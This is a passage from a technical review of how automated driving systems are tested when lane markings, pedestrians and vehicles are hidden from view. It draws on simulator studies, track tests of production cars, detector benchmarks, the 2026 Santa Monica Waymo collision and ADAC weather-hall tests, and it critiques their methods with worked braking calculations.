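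A car can fail this standard without leaving its lane. In the worked example, a deviation of 0.285 m would leave nearly 0.57 m between the car and the line. At 45 mph, a heading error of a third of a degree takes the car past the threshold in 2.5 s. The 92.31% figure is evidence that openpilot's steering went wrong very often, but not that it would have crossed the line that often on a wide road. Attributing the deviation to the damage also requires knowing the share of frames in which openpilot exceeded 0.285 m on the same road without the damage.

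The test may also have been harder than ordinary driving, because openpilot had only 5 to 10 m of unaltered road before the damage began, which left it little chance to form a good estimate of the lane.

Even so, the closed-loop result is a reason not to rely on recognition scores. Road damage affected the five detectors least, but it caused openpilot to steer badly off course. This may be because the recognition score counts every line in the image, while steering depends mostly on the two beside the car. The choice of cases or openpilot's own lane model could also explain the difference.

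Apollo, Baidu's driving software, halts when a lane line is in its way, so the researchers scored it by whether it stopped. It stopped in six of eight tests. Stopping for a shadow on a busy road is dangerous, but less so than steering into a wall. The two measures are too different to show which system did better.

A newer dataset, LanEvil++, extends this work. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) uses its scenes for closed-loop tests of openpilot and LMDrive, an end-to-end driving system built on a vision-language model, and judges both by their final driving decisions. LMDrive has no separate curve-fitting step, so comparing the two systems can help test whether that step makes a car vulnerable to false lines.

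Researchers have also begun to study production cars outside the simulator. *OpenLKA* (2025) is a dataset of lane keeping assist in recent car models on real roads, and *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) concerns production systems that do not warn the driver. Real-road recordings avoid a simulator's simplifications, but they rarely include a control run on the same road with clean, uncovered markings.

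### Replacing hidden lines with a map

A team at Western Michigan University tested whether a stored map could replace lines that the camera cannot see. Carow, Kadav and colleagues (2023), in *Projecting Lane Lines from Proxy High-Definition Maps for Automated Vehicle Perception*, made their own map of two routes. One was part of a test track, with a straight followed by a bend among trees, and the other was a winding campus road. The procedure had four stages:

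1. The researchers recorded the position of points along both lane lines with a satellite receiver, mostly to within 1 to 3 cm. The points were 50 ft apart on the track and about 10 ft apart on the campus road. Software joined them into smooth lines.
2. A human drove a car along each route at no more than 25 mph while a camera and a second satellite receiver recorded the trip.
3. Software found the yellow and white pixels of the lane lines in the video and covered them with circles the colour of the road.
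4. Using the car's position and heading, the software calculated where the mapped lines should appear in each image and drew them there.

The projected lines matched the real ones very well on straight stretches but drifted from them on bends. They also drifted among the trees, where the satellite receiver switched to a less accurate mode.

The errors on bends came mainly from the heading, which the sensor did not report often enough. At 25 mph on a bend with a radius of 50 m, a car turns by about 13 degrees per second, so a heading that is a tenth of a second old is off by 1.3 degrees and misplaces a line 20 m ahead by 45 cm. The receiver's position error on the campus road was only about 5 cm. The researchers used a motion sensor to update the heading between readings, but this did not remove the drift.

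The researchers judged the match by eye and left a numerical measure to later work. They claim that the method solves the problem of hidden lane lines, but the study shows only that a map can supply usable lines on a straight road at low speed. A human steered throughout and no control system used the projected lines, so the study did not test whether a car can stay in its lane with them.

Carow and colleagues acknowledge that the covering was also imperfect. It hid only the pixels that the colour filter found, so a learned lane detector might still pick up traces of paint.

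### Track tests with production cars

Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020), researchers at Duke University, observed the driving response itself in *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, a study for a road-safety centre based at the University of North Carolina. They borrowed three 2018 Model 3s through a car-sharing service and tested them on a closed track 40 ft wide.

In the main test, the lane markings ended before two sharp curves of about 120 and 190 degrees. Each car made ten runs at 35 mph with Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, switched on. The driver kept his hands off the wheel and ignored every alert. The markings in the curves were missing rather than hidden, but the effect on the camera was much the same as if fresh snow had covered them.

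The cars stayed under control and came to a safe stop in all 30 runs. However, they first alerted the driver in three very different places:

| Average distance into the curves | Time at 35 mph | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 m | 2.4 s | 0 runs | 5 runs | 0 runs |
| 194 m | 12 s | 9 runs | 0 runs | 6 runs |
| 380 m | 24 s | 1 run | 5 runs | 4 runs |

After the first alert, the sequence hardly varied. A second alert came 10 s later and a third 5 s after that, and then the car slowed to a stop. In the ten slowest runs, the car therefore drove for nearly 40 s without markings or hands on the wheel before it began to stop.

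The first alert was probably related to the markings, even though it used the same message as Autopilot's routine reminder to hold the wheel. By Tesla's documented formula, a routine reminder at 35 mph is due after about 52 s, but every alert in the test came within about 30 s of switching Autopilot on.

According to Bauchwitz and Cummings, Tesla's documentation calls for an alert within 0.4 s of the markings disappearing. In all 30 runs, the cars failed to meet this standard but stayed on the track. They must have steered by something other than the markings, perhaps the edge of the asphalt. If so, an alert may have come late partly because the system still had a usable path, although the driver had no way to know this.

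The differences between the cars are also hard to explain. They ran different software versions, and Car 2 had a newer computer chip. Light levels were higher in the runs with the earliest alerts, but the statistical evidence that light affected the alerts was marginal. A tester with only one of these cars would have reached a very different conclusion about when the model warns its driver.

A second test, at 25 mph, used conflicting lines. A solid yellow line directed the cars out of the right-hand lane, but the original white dashes remained visible. Seven traffic cones blocked the lane farther on. Cars 1 and 3 avoided the cones in all 20 of their runs, but Car 2 steered towards them in all ten of its runs and the driver had to intervene. No alert sounded in 14 of the 30 runs. The researchers could not tell whether the successful cars had followed the yellow line or reacted to the cones.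 Extra runs without cones could have distinguished between these explanations.

In a third test, which could serve as a control for covered markings, the lane markings were fully visible. The driver nudged the wheel so that the car drifted towards the edge of the road at 35 mph. With emergency lane departure assistance switched on, the cars steered back in only 21% of runs. They sounded an alarm without steering in about 30% and did nothing in about half.

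In a follow-up, *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment*, Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang (2022) compared normal lane markings with degraded ones that were shorter, irregularly spaced and shaped like a C on its side. The degraded markings imitate worn paint rather than covered paint. The researchers drove three cars of each of two unnamed models at 40 mph towards a dummy pedestrian crossing the track. The degraded stretch began 600 ft before the dummy.

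The first model gave no alerts in 120 runs with either kind of marking. The second prompted the driver to hold the wheel in 25 of its 123 runs, all with degraded markings. Of these, 19 were in one car, six were in another, and none were in the third.

Cummings and colleagues attribute the requests from those two cars entirely to the loss of lane lines. This is plausible, since the requests never occurred with normal markings. But the requests came when the cars were about 140 ft from the dummy on average, after almost 8 s on the degraded stretch, so the dummy may have contributed. Runs with degraded markings and no dummy would show whether it did. The degraded markings did not appear to affect automatic braking.

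### What a car should do when the markings vanish

The car can follow the vehicle ahead, use a map, slow down, or hand over to the driver with a warning. The best choice depends on how long the markings are missing and whether a driver can take over. For a gap of a few metres on a straight road, the car should continue. If the markings are fully covered, an automated driving system has to find another guide or stop safely.

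To score any of these responses, the tester has to know where the lane is while its markings are covered. The simplest solution is to survey the lines before covering them, then measure the car's lateral offset from the surveyed lane centre.

| Response | Main measure | Run that would expose a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the vehicle ahead | Offset from the centre of the real lane | The vehicle ahead drifts over the line or takes an exit |
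| Use the map | Offset from the centre of the real lane | A bend, a road under trees, or a lane that has moved since the survey |
| Slow down | Speed lost, and time to lane crossing | A gap so short that braking is needless |
| Hand over with a warning | Time from the warning to the lane crossing | A driver who does not respond |

When the vehicle ahead hides the lane markings, an automated car can use that vehicle's path as a guide to where the road goes, but it may also copy the vehicle's mistakes. If the vehicle ahead stays in its lane throughout a test, a car that only follows it will score as well as one that detects the lane independently.

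On a snowy road, the painted lane may not be the right place to drive. Drivers who can't see the lines make their own tracks, and a car that follows its map exactly could straddle two of them. A tester who includes other traffic should therefore decide beforehand whether the car is expected to follow the painted lane or the tracks.

Slowing down gives the car or the driver more time to correct an error, though it doesn't help the car find the lane. The tester should compare the car's speed with its speed in the control run and check that it did not brake hard enough to endanger traffic behind.

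A handover is useful only if the warning comes early enough. In the worked example, the car crosses the line 2.4 s after its heading goes wrong. If the driver takes 2.5 s to respond, a warning given at the moment of the error is too late. The system should warn as soon as it detects that the paint ends ahead, while its estimate of the lane is still good. If the paint ends 40 m ahead, a car travelling at 20 m/s has 2 s before it reaches the gap.

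Testers should not count every handover as a success. In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, tested lane-keeping systems on hilly roads, where a crest can hide the markings beyond it. According to Green Car Reports, the system in a BMW 5-Series switched off almost half the time when it lost the markings going over a hill, forcing the driver to intervene. The Teslas' systems never switched off, but an older Model S touched or crossed a line 13 times on the hills. A test that counted only line crossings could favour the BMW even if its driver had no time to react, while counting only switch-offs would favour the Tesla.

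Some manufacturers do not claim that their systems work when lane markings are partly hidden. According to Tesla's *Lane Assist*, a page of the Model 3 manual, the car steers away from an occupied neighbouring lane only at 40 to 145 km/h, on major roads with clearly visible lane markings. If a tester covers the markings and this function does nothing, it has behaved as the manual describes. The tester should still record whether the car gave any indication that the function was unavailable, because a driver who relies on it may not notice that the markings are hidden.

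## Partly and fully hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles

An automated car has to do more to handle a hidden road user than a hidden sign, because the road user may move while out of view. The car has to detect people and vehicles that are only partly visible, keep track of them when they disappear, and pass parked vehicles slowly enough to stop for someone it has not yet detected.

Occlusion is common. Gilroy and colleagues cite an analysis of the Caltech Pedestrian dataset in which over 70% of pedestrians were occluded in at least one frame.

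### Detection at each occlusion level

Gilroy and colleagues ran seven pedestrian detectors on their 820 pedestrians, whose occlusion levels they had calculated from the visible body parts. The study measured only recognition in still images, and the detectors date from 2015 to 2019. Current detectors would probably score higher, so how scores fall as occlusion increases is more useful than the scores themselves.

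In general, the detectors missed many more pedestrians once over half of the body was hidden. The table gives each detector's mean average precision (mAP) over the whole test set. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more pedestrians, makes fewer false reports and places its boxes more accurately.

| Detector | mAP | Result under occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| CenterNet | 0.533 | Highest mAP for pedestrians up to 80% hidden |
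| SSDlite | 0.464 | Still found most pedestrians at 60% hidden, with very many false reports |
| SSD | 0.412 | Much the same as SSDlite, but with a lower mAP at almost every level |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.411 | Highest mAP above 80% hidden |
| R-FCN | 0.411 | Higher mAP than SSD above 60% hidden |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.398 | Few false reports, but found fewer pedestrians than Mask R-CNN above 40% hidden |
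| RetinaNet | 0.361 | Began to miss many more pedestrians at about 30% hidden |

SSD and SSDlite found the most pedestrians at high occlusion levels, but they would be hard to use in a car because they also produced roughly 100 times as many false detections as Faster R-CNN. In one image of a partly hidden pedestrian, Faster R-CNN produced four detections and gave the real pedestrian a confidence of 88%. SSD produced 84 detections and gave her only about 20%. A car can't brake for all 84, so its software has to ignore weak detections, and a confidence threshold of 30% would remove the pedestrian along with most of the errors.

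The mAP score may also exaggerate the effect on driving. It averages results over ten thresholds for the overlap between the detector's box and the correct one, from 50% to 95%. A detector that finds a half-hidden pedestrian but draws a box with a 72% overlap meets only five of the ten. That box might be good enough for braking, though a car also needs an accurate position to judge whether the pedestrian is in its path.

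The ranking depends on the images, too. On the KITTI street recordings, where occlusion is only one of several difficulties, Mask R-CNN did best.

### Covering the upper or the lower body

Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, compared the effects of hiding the upper and lower halves of pedestrians. They trained a small version of the YOLO detector on KITTI images and tested it on images where they had pasted either a cardboard box over each pedestrian's upper half, as if carried, or a brick wall over the lower half. This study also tested recognition in still images, and YOLO has changed a great deal since.

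| Change to the image | Average confidence | mAP for pedestrians | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.844 | 0.874 | – |
| Wall over the lower half | 0.81 | 0.817 | 1.0% |
| Box over the upper half | 0.704 | 0.791 | 8.3% |
| Colour removed | 0.816 | 0.814 | 14.3% |
| Colour removed and box over the upper half | 0.698 | 0.784 | 26.8% |

A detection counted as lost if its confidence fell by more than 0.5 or it disappeared altogether.

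The share of lost detections is a better guide to danger here than the average confidence, which is misleading because it probably leaves out pedestrians whom the model missed completely. A car would not brake for those pedestrians. Removing the colour lost 14.3% of detections, which should have lowered the average by at least 0.07 if missed pedestrians counted as zero, but it fell by only 0.03.

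Henriksson and colleagues conclude that the upper body matters considerably more for detection than the legs. This is plausible, but a cardboard box covered the upper body while a brick wall covered the legs. The box may impair detection more than the wall, whichever half it covers. Swapping the two would separate the effect of the body part from that of the occluder.

The researchers also trained a model only on the lower halves of pedestrians. With the box in place, its average confidence was 0.766, and it was more confident than the full-body model in 60% of the test samples. A car could run the lower-body model whenever the full-body model is unsure, though this would require extra computing. The researchers did not test whether a car would then brake earlier.

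They left vehicles out partly because they thought other objects seldom hide enough of a car or truck to change its apparent shape. That seems wrong for city traffic. In a queue, each vehicle hides most of the one ahead of it, and a row of parked cars may leave only the front corner visible when a car is pulling out.

### Losing a pedestrian for a few frames

A brief loss of detection is dangerous if the car changes its plan because of it. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, observed this in closed-loop simulation with Baidu's Apollo 7.0, released in December 2021. Fuzzing means repeatedly altering a test automatically and keeping the changes that expose more weaknesses. The fuzzing program added, removed, moved and turned pedestrians and vehicles. It ran 1,200 short simulations, and the researchers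 then let the most worrying ones continue for up to 45 s.

In one of these, the following happened:

1. Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path that took her into account.
2. It failed to detect her for a few frames and planned a new path as if she were not there.
3. About half a second before the collision, it began to detect her in every frame.
4. It braked, but too late, and hit her.

Apollo had detected her in 45% of frames over the four seconds before its detection became reliable. Pham and colleagues do not attribute the lost detections to an occluder, so this is evidence of how a gap in detection can affect driving, not of how often occlusion causes one. A pole or a passing cyclist could plausibly cause a gap of the same length.

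Testers should report the longest gap in detection as well as the percentage of frames in which the system detects the pedestrian, because the percentage alone does not fully describe the danger. A system that processes ten frames a second and misses every other one still detects the pedestrian about every 0.2 s. Another system with the same percentage could miss the pedestrian for two seconds straight, during which a car at 30 km/h travels 17 m.

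Apollo detected pedestrians much less reliably than vehicles in these simulations, even with its camera and lidar combined. When the program chose changes to activate as many parts of the recognition models as possible, the median detection rate was about 30% of frames for pedestrians and 80% for vehicles. The program searched for difficult scenes, so detection rates would probably be higher in ordinary traffic.

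Apollo's planning rules add to the problem. According to its documentation, the software plans a path around pedestrians it detects more than 15 m away, but stops temporarily if it detects them on its path within 15 m. If it first detects a pedestrian at 10 m, it has already planned a path that doesn't account for them. In some runs, Apollo slowed down in time but then followed the pedestrian and ended up in the wrong lane or on the pavement, a failure that an occlusion test counting only collisions would miss.

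### Remembering a road user who has disappeared

Apollo might have avoided the pedestrian if it had kept her in its plan after it stopped detecting her. The production cars that kept traffic signs in memory for 60 s only had to store a position, but for a pedestrian the software also has to estimate where she has gone. At 5 km/h she walks 4.2 m in three seconds, enough to take her from the pavement to the middle of the lane.

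*BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds this kind of memory to SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that drives from camera images. Before using each new set of images, BeyondSight predicts where the road users it has already detected have moved. It then detects road users in the images. Finally, it merges the two sets of estimates, keeping the one with the higher confidence when both are for the same road user.

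Papais and colleagues also had to change the training data. Researchers using nuScenes usually drop any object that has no lidar or radar points at a given moment, so a model is not rewarded for remembering it and may even be penalised for a false detection. The team filled in the missing positions from the object's movement before and after the gap. The new labels make up about 30% of the enlarged total of 1.33 million. They include road users beyond the sensors' range as well as those behind an occluder, so the results do not concern occlusion alone.

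| Model | Training labels | mAP for unobservable road users |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | Standard | 0 |
| SparseDrive with the movement prediction | Standard | 0 |
| SparseDrive | With the missing positions | 0.021 |
| SparseDrive with the movement prediction | With the missing positions | 0.126 |
| BeyondSight | With the missing positions | 0.249 |

Neither the memory nor the new labels helped much without the other. Even the full model scored far lower on unobservable road users than on visible ones, where its mAP was 0.421.

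To see whether the memory improved the planned paths, Papais and colleagues then chose 600 samples in which a hidden, moving road user would come within 12 m of the planned path during the next four seconds. SparseDrive's paths were on average 0.64 m from the human driver's path, and BeyondSight's were 0.56 m from it. The collision rate was 0.163 for SparseDrive and 0.08 for BeyondSight.

Papais and colleagues give no unit for those two collision rates, but the rates are almost certainly percentages. The validation set has 150 scenes of about 20 s, sampled twice a second, or about 6,000 samples. If the rates were fractions, SparseDrive would have collided in 16.3% of the 600 difficult samples, and its rate for the whole set would be at least 1.6%. The reported rate is 0.08%.

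The collision rates are too low to support much of a conclusion. For 600 samples, 0.163% is about one collision and 0.08% is about half of one. (Fractions are possible because the score averages the results for one, two and three seconds ahead.) BeyondSight may well be safer, but "half the collisions" would be a very strong claim for such a small difference. The test was also open-loop, so both rates are for planned paths that no car drove.

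Papais and colleagues warn that BeyondSight can keep a road user in memory who is no longer there, and that their labels may miss sudden stops and turns behind an occluder. Suppose a pedestrian walks behind a parked truck and stops. A car that predicts she will come out at the other end may brake unnecessarily. A test of memory should include separate runs in which she keeps walking, stops and turns back.

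BeyondSight can track a hidden road user only if it detected them before they were hidden, so it can't account for a child who was already behind a van when the car entered the street.

### A child who steps out from behind a van

Suppose a child walks out from behind a parked van at 5 km/h and first becomes visible 2 m from the path of an approaching car. She reaches the path 1.44 s later. Suppose also that the car would arrive at that moment if it did not react, and that it takes 0.5 s to start braking and then slows at 7 m/s².

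| Speed of the car | Distance available | Covered during the delay | Covered while braking | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 12.0 m | 4.2 m | 5.0 m | 9.1 m |
| 50 km/h | 20.0 m | 6.9 m | 13.8 m | 20.7 m |

At 30 km/h, the car stops almost 3 m short of the pedestrian. At 50 km/h, it would need another 70 cm to stop in time, and it is still moving at about 11 km/h when it reaches the line she is walking along. By then she is about 80 cm into the car's path, so it hits her.

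The highest speed from which the car can stop in time is:

highest speed = 2 × a × (T − d)

Here a is the deceleration, T is the time between the child's appearance and her arrival in the car's path, and d is the delay before braking. In this example, the result is 2 × 7 × (1.44 − 0.5) = 13.2 m/s, or 47 km/h. Small changes in the assumptions have large effects on the result.

| Change from the example | Highest speed |
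|---|---|
| None | 47 km/h |
| The delay is 1 s | 22 km/h |
| The car brakes at 5 m/s² | 34 km/h |
| Braking takes 0.6 s to build up to 7 m/s² | 33 km/h |
| The road is wet and the car brakes at 2.5 m/s² | 17 km/h |
| The child runs at 10 km/h | 11 km/h |
| The car passes 1 m closer to the van | 11 km/h |
| The car passes 1 m farther from the van | 84 km/h |

Leaving an extra metre beside the van helps far more than faster recognition could. If the software reacted with no delay, the highest speed would be 73 km/h.

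Partial occlusion also matters here because the child comes into view gradually. If she measures 30 cm from front to back, her whole body takes about 0.2 s to pass the edge of the van. A detector that needs to see half of her loses roughly 0.1 s, which lowers the highest speed by about 5 km/h. A detector that can recognise her from one leg and an arm would avoid most of that loss.

The car is therefore expected to slow down before the child is visible. If it passes the van at 50 km/h, it is driving too fast for this example, and even perfect braking after she appears would not fully make up for that if she were running. The tester should record the car's speed and its distance from the van when the child first becomes visible, and score them separately from the braking. A control run with the van but no child would show whether the car slows down for parked vehicles, and comparing it with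 a run with neither would show by how much.

Euro NCAP's assessment of new vehicles includes a test in which a child comes out from behind parked cars. If a test of this kind prescribes the car's speed, it can score only what the car does after the child appears. This is reasonable for a driver assistance system, since the human driver chooses the speed. An automated driving system chooses its own speed, so the test would leave out its most important decision, which is how fast to approach the parked cars.

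### Controlling when the hidden road user appears

Simulation allows far more variation than track testing. The Driving in Occlusion Simulation benchmark has four scenarios with 25 cases each. Twenty-five cases are enough to reveal a serious weakness but too few to demonstrate safety. Each case counts for 4 percentage points of a scenario's score, and a system that avoids a collision in all 25 could still collide in up to about 11% of similar cases (at 95% confidence).

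Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, generate encounters in which the tester sets the time between the road user's appearance and the possible collision. They start from recorded traffic in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Such encounters are extremely rare in the recordings themselves. Simply replaying 33,648 of them produced three that met the team's conditions. OnCue works as follows:

1. A simulated reference car follows the recorded route and responds to the recorded traffic, but not to the road user that OnCue adds.
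2. The tester chooses where the reference car would hit the added road user, and how long before that she should become visible.
3. OnCue calculates a hidden starting point and the place where she should first appear, and a learned model fills in a natural movement between them.
4. A search program tries up to 1,316 combinations of braking, accelerating and steering to find out whether the reference car could have avoided her.

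The program searches for a safe manoeuvre twice, starting once when the hidden road user appears and once when she would have become visible if the occluder were transparent. The encounter tests reaction if the program finds a safe manoeuvre from the later start, and anticipation if it finds one only from the earlier start. This helps avoid tests that no vehicle could pass, but the program knows in advance how everyone will move, and a driver does not.

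In 90.1% to 96.6% of the valid encounters, depending on the type of road user, the times of appearance and possible collision were both within 0.2 s of those requested.

Ma and colleagues then ran planning software in closed-loop simulation. In one experiment, they repeated the same situations with 1, 2 and 3 s between the hidden road user appearing and a possible collision. PDM-Closed, a planner that compares several candidate paths, collided with cyclists in 59.1% of cases at 1 s and 5.5% at 3 s. Fewer collisions are expected with more warning time, but the cyclist also rode faster in the shorter cases to cover the same distance, so warning time alone does not explain the difference.

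LatentDriver, a learned planner, did worse with more time. In 29 situations with cyclists, it avoided a collision at 1 s but not at 3 s. In the 1 s versions it was typically about a second ahead of the reference car, and in the 3 s versions it mostly didn't brake. It probably avoided the fast cyclists by passing before they arrived. A tester who used only the 1 s version might have concluded that it reacted quickly.

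The encounters that test anticipation most resemble the case of the child behind the van. The next table gives their collision rates for pedestrians and vehicles, first with the occluders in place and then with the planner able to see through them. It also gives the distance the planner typically drove in four seconds when nobody stepped out.

| Planner | Pedestrians: hidden / seen through | Distance | Vehicles: hidden / seen through | Distance |
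|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule that follows visible traffic | 100% / 7.2% | 40.9 m | 100% / 3.7% | 62.7 m |
| Same rule, driving slower everywhere | 11.6% / 3.1% | 23.9 m | 11.1% / 2.3% | 36.7 m |
| Same rule, imagining hidden road users | 23.7% / 7.2% | 17.1 m | 16.0% / 3.7% | 49.3 m |
| PDM-Closed | 83.8% / 53.5% | 41.1 m | 69.4% / 44.7% | 60.8 m |
| LatentDriver | 73.9% / 73.9% | 45.6 m | 90.3% / 90.3% | 63.7 m |

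The 100% in the first row largely results from the test design, because the reference car uses nearly the same rule and the search had found no safe manoeuvre for it after the road user appeared. Driving slower everywhere cut collisions with pedestrians to 11.6%, but the car covered only 58% of the distance. With pedestrians, the planner that modelled possible hidden road users was slower and less safe than this policy. With vehicles, it was slightly less safe but drove a third farther. The best way to anticipate hidden road users may therefore depend on which type could be behind the occluder.

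The slower planners' low collision rates call for some caution. A car that arrives after a pedestrian has crossed avoids a collision, but this is weak evidence that it would have responded safely to one who crossed later. Ma and colleagues also count successes, which exclude runs in which the car arrived late or never triggered the pedestrian to start walking. The slow planner succeeded in only 6.1% of the pedestrian tests.

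LatentDriver's results did not change when it could see through the occluders. The researchers suspect that the planner receives only the objects within a limited area around the car, so the pedestrian could be missing from its input even when visible. This would resemble a perception fault, but it would not depend on how much of the pedestrian was hidden.

Many of the collisions with hidden road users were avoidable even without earlier warning. The team examined 56 encounters in which PDM-Closed had a collision when the occluders were in place but not when it could see through them. In 35 of these, the search found a safe manoeuvre that began only after the road user appeared.

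After training on the safe manoeuvres, LatentDriver collided in 23.7% of new encounters where reacting could prevent a collision, compared with 78.4% after the same amount of training on ordinary recordings. It also drove 12.7 m less over eight seconds when nobody stepped out. Slower driving does not explain the whole improvement, because in tests where the planner trained on safe manoeuvres drove at least as far as the one trained on ordinary recordings, its collision rate was still 35 percentage points lower.

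One limitation of OnCue is that the recorded vehicles can't brake or swerve for the added road user, who came into contact with one of these vehicles in 124 of the 644 closed-loop tests. More importantly, OnCue leaves out recognition errors, as other geometric models do. It counts a road user as visible once a straight line from the sensor reaches any part of their body in three consecutive frames, even if they are 95% hidden. The tests therefore measure planning with nearly perfect perception, and a car that also had to recognize the road user would usually have less time than the nominal 1, 2 or 3 s.

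### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board hit a child in Santa Monica, California. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation five days later. According to its opening document (NHTSA, 2026), the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, towards an elementary school within two blocks. This happened during normal school drop-off hours, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

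Santa Monica police added that, according to preliminary information, the child had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard (Axios, *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, 2026). Police said first responders had reported no injuries, while Waymo later reported minor injuries to the regulator.

The details of how the car responded come from Waymo. Its statement, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), says that the company voluntarily contacted the regulator on the day of the collision. According to the statement, as quoted in Education Week (2026), the system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and the car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit her.

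If those speeds are right, a car travelling about 1 mph slower would have stopped just before reaching her, assuming it began braking at the same point and with the same constant deceleration. Braking distance at constant deceleration is proportional to the difference between the squares of the initial and final speeds, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from √(17² − 6²), or just under 16 mph.

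Automotive Testing Technology International reports Waymo's claim that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph (22.5 km/h). The figure comes from a computer model that Waymo describes as peer-reviewed, but it is still an estimate by the company whose car is under investigation.

The comparison also covers only part of the expected response. If both the car and the modelled driver were travelling at 17 mph and braked at 7 m/s², a driver who started to brake about 0.3 s later than the car would have hit the child at 14 mph. The claim would then be only that the car reacted faster at the same speed. A careful human might have approached double-parked vehicles outside a school at 12 mph. On the same assumptions, that driver would have stopped before reaching the child if the modelled reaction time was longer than about a third of a second.

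NHTSA is investigating how the car approached as well as how it braked, including whether it "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The agency expects to examine how Waymo's system is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits. In a later request for information, it asked Waymo whether that behaviour varies from place to place and why.

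The collision was not an occlusion test, and the order of events alone does not prove that the SUV caused it. A tester could still recreate the scene on a closed track with a parked SUV and a child dummy. Runs at 17, 14 and 12 mph would show how much the outcome depended on speed, and runs without the SUV would show how much earlier the car could have started braking.

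## Finding which part of the system failed

When a car fails an occlusion test, the fault may lie in perception, planning or control, and each needs a different repair. For example, a better camera will not help if the car detected the pedestrian and kept driving. To locate the fault, a tester has to know what the car detected and how it responded in the same run.

### Four combinations of detection and response

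| | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Target detected in time | The car probably responded to the target | Planning or control failed, or the detection was inaccurate |
| Target not detected in time | Something else produced the response | Perception failed, or too little of the target was visible |

A correct response does not prove that the car detected the target. The car may have stopped at a half-hidden sign because the sign was on its map, because it had stored an earlier detection, or because the car ahead stopped. It may also have avoided hitting a pedestrian because it was going fast enough to pass before she reached the road.

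A car can respond wrongly even when it has detected the target. It may have placed a pedestrian on the pavement when she was in the road, or located her correctly but wrongly predicted that she would wait. It may also have planned to stop and then braked too weakly.

A car may detect a stop sign only when it is 5 m away, too late to stop. If the log records only whether the sign ever appeared in the object list, this run will look like a successful detection, and the failure will be attributed to the wrong part of the system.

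Separate totals for detection and response can hide the cause of a failure. In an invented example, two cars each make 20 runs towards a partly hidden stop sign.

| Result (invented) | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the sign and stopped | 14 runs | 8 runs |
| Detected the sign but did not stop | 0 runs | 6 runs |
| Did not detect the sign but stopped | 0 runs | 6 runs |
| Did not detect the sign and did not stop | 6 runs | 0 runs |

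Both cars detected the sign in 70% of runs and stopped in 70%. Car A failed to stop only when it missed the sign, so better detection might fix all of its failures. Car B detected the sign in all six runs where it failed to stop, so better detection would not fix those failures.

### Production cars in fog, rain and glare

Testers of production cars usually have to infer what the car detected from its warnings, display and braking. The German motoring club ADAC did this in 2026 with six cars in a weather hall. These were visibility tests rather than occlusion tests, because fog and rain degrade the view of the whole scene, leaving no occlusion level to measure. They are still useful because some of the cars showed signs of detecting an obstacle but did not brake for it.

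Each car drove at 30 km/h towards either a stationary vehicle or a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h. According to Interia's *Twoje auto hamuje samo?*, ADAC planned three runs per scenario but could stop after two if the results agreed. The scores ranged from 92% for the Mercedes CLA to 38% for the BYD Seal, and no car passed every scenario.

The Tesla Model Y, which uses only cameras, coped with rain and light fog. Kurier's *Tesla, BYD oder Mercedes* reports that in harder conditions it recognised the obstacles or gave a warning but did not make an emergency stop. According to the Hungarian news site Origo, the car recognised the pedestrian in all conditions but in several cases did not react. Interia reports that it warned the driver in every scenario.

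A warning is good evidence that the Tesla detected something, but perception may still have been the part that failed. A needless emergency stop is more dangerous than a needless beep, so a designer may require a higher detection confidence for braking than for a warning. Fog could have kept the confidence high enough for a warning but too low for braking. The detection may also have come too late, or the planning software may have misjudged the danger. We can't tell from the warning alone which of these happened.

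In one case, in light fog with rain, the Mercedes recognised a crossing pedestrian dummy and began to brake, then released the brakes for no apparent reason. Origo reports that the car hit the dummy. It had stopped without a collision in dense fog.

The Mercedes had clearly detected the pedestrian at first. It may then have lost her, as Apollo lost a pedestrian for a few frames in simulation, or it may have kept detecting her but calculated that she would be out of the way. At 5 km/h, she needs 1.3 s to cross the path of a car 1.8 m wide, and an error of half a metre in her position would shift the calculated time at which she is clear by 0.36 s. In that case, the planning software's decision would have been reasonable but based on a wrong position. A fault in the brake control is also possible.

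A fault like this is easy to miss with so few repeats. If a car released its brakes in one run in five, there would be a 64% chance that the first two runs would not show the fault and the testers would move on.

The overall scores are even less useful for identifying the cause. The Tesla scored 78% and the Subaru Impreza 77%, but the Subaru warned the driver that visibility was limited and switched its system off in a controlled way, which ADAC considered exemplary. The BYD hardly reacted in heavy rain or dense fog and gave no warning that its system was impaired. An outside observer can't tell whether it failed to detect the obstacles or detected them and did nothing.

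The Nio EL6 has a camera, radar and lidar, but it still reacted too little or not at all in fog with visibility below 20 m. From 30 km/h, a car that reacts within 1 s and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 13 m to stop, so there would have been enough room to stop for an obstacle that first became detectable at just under 20 m.

Emergency braking can fail even when a human driver could easily see the pedestrian. ADAC's press release *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026) describes a later study of six vehicles, in which emergency braking systems failed to cope with reflective work clothing and children's clothing, which people wear so that drivers can see them better. If a dummy in a reflective jacket steps out from behind a van and the car does not brake, the tester should repeat the run with the dummy in ordinary clothes before concluding that the van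 caused the failure.

### The same scene with and without the occlusion

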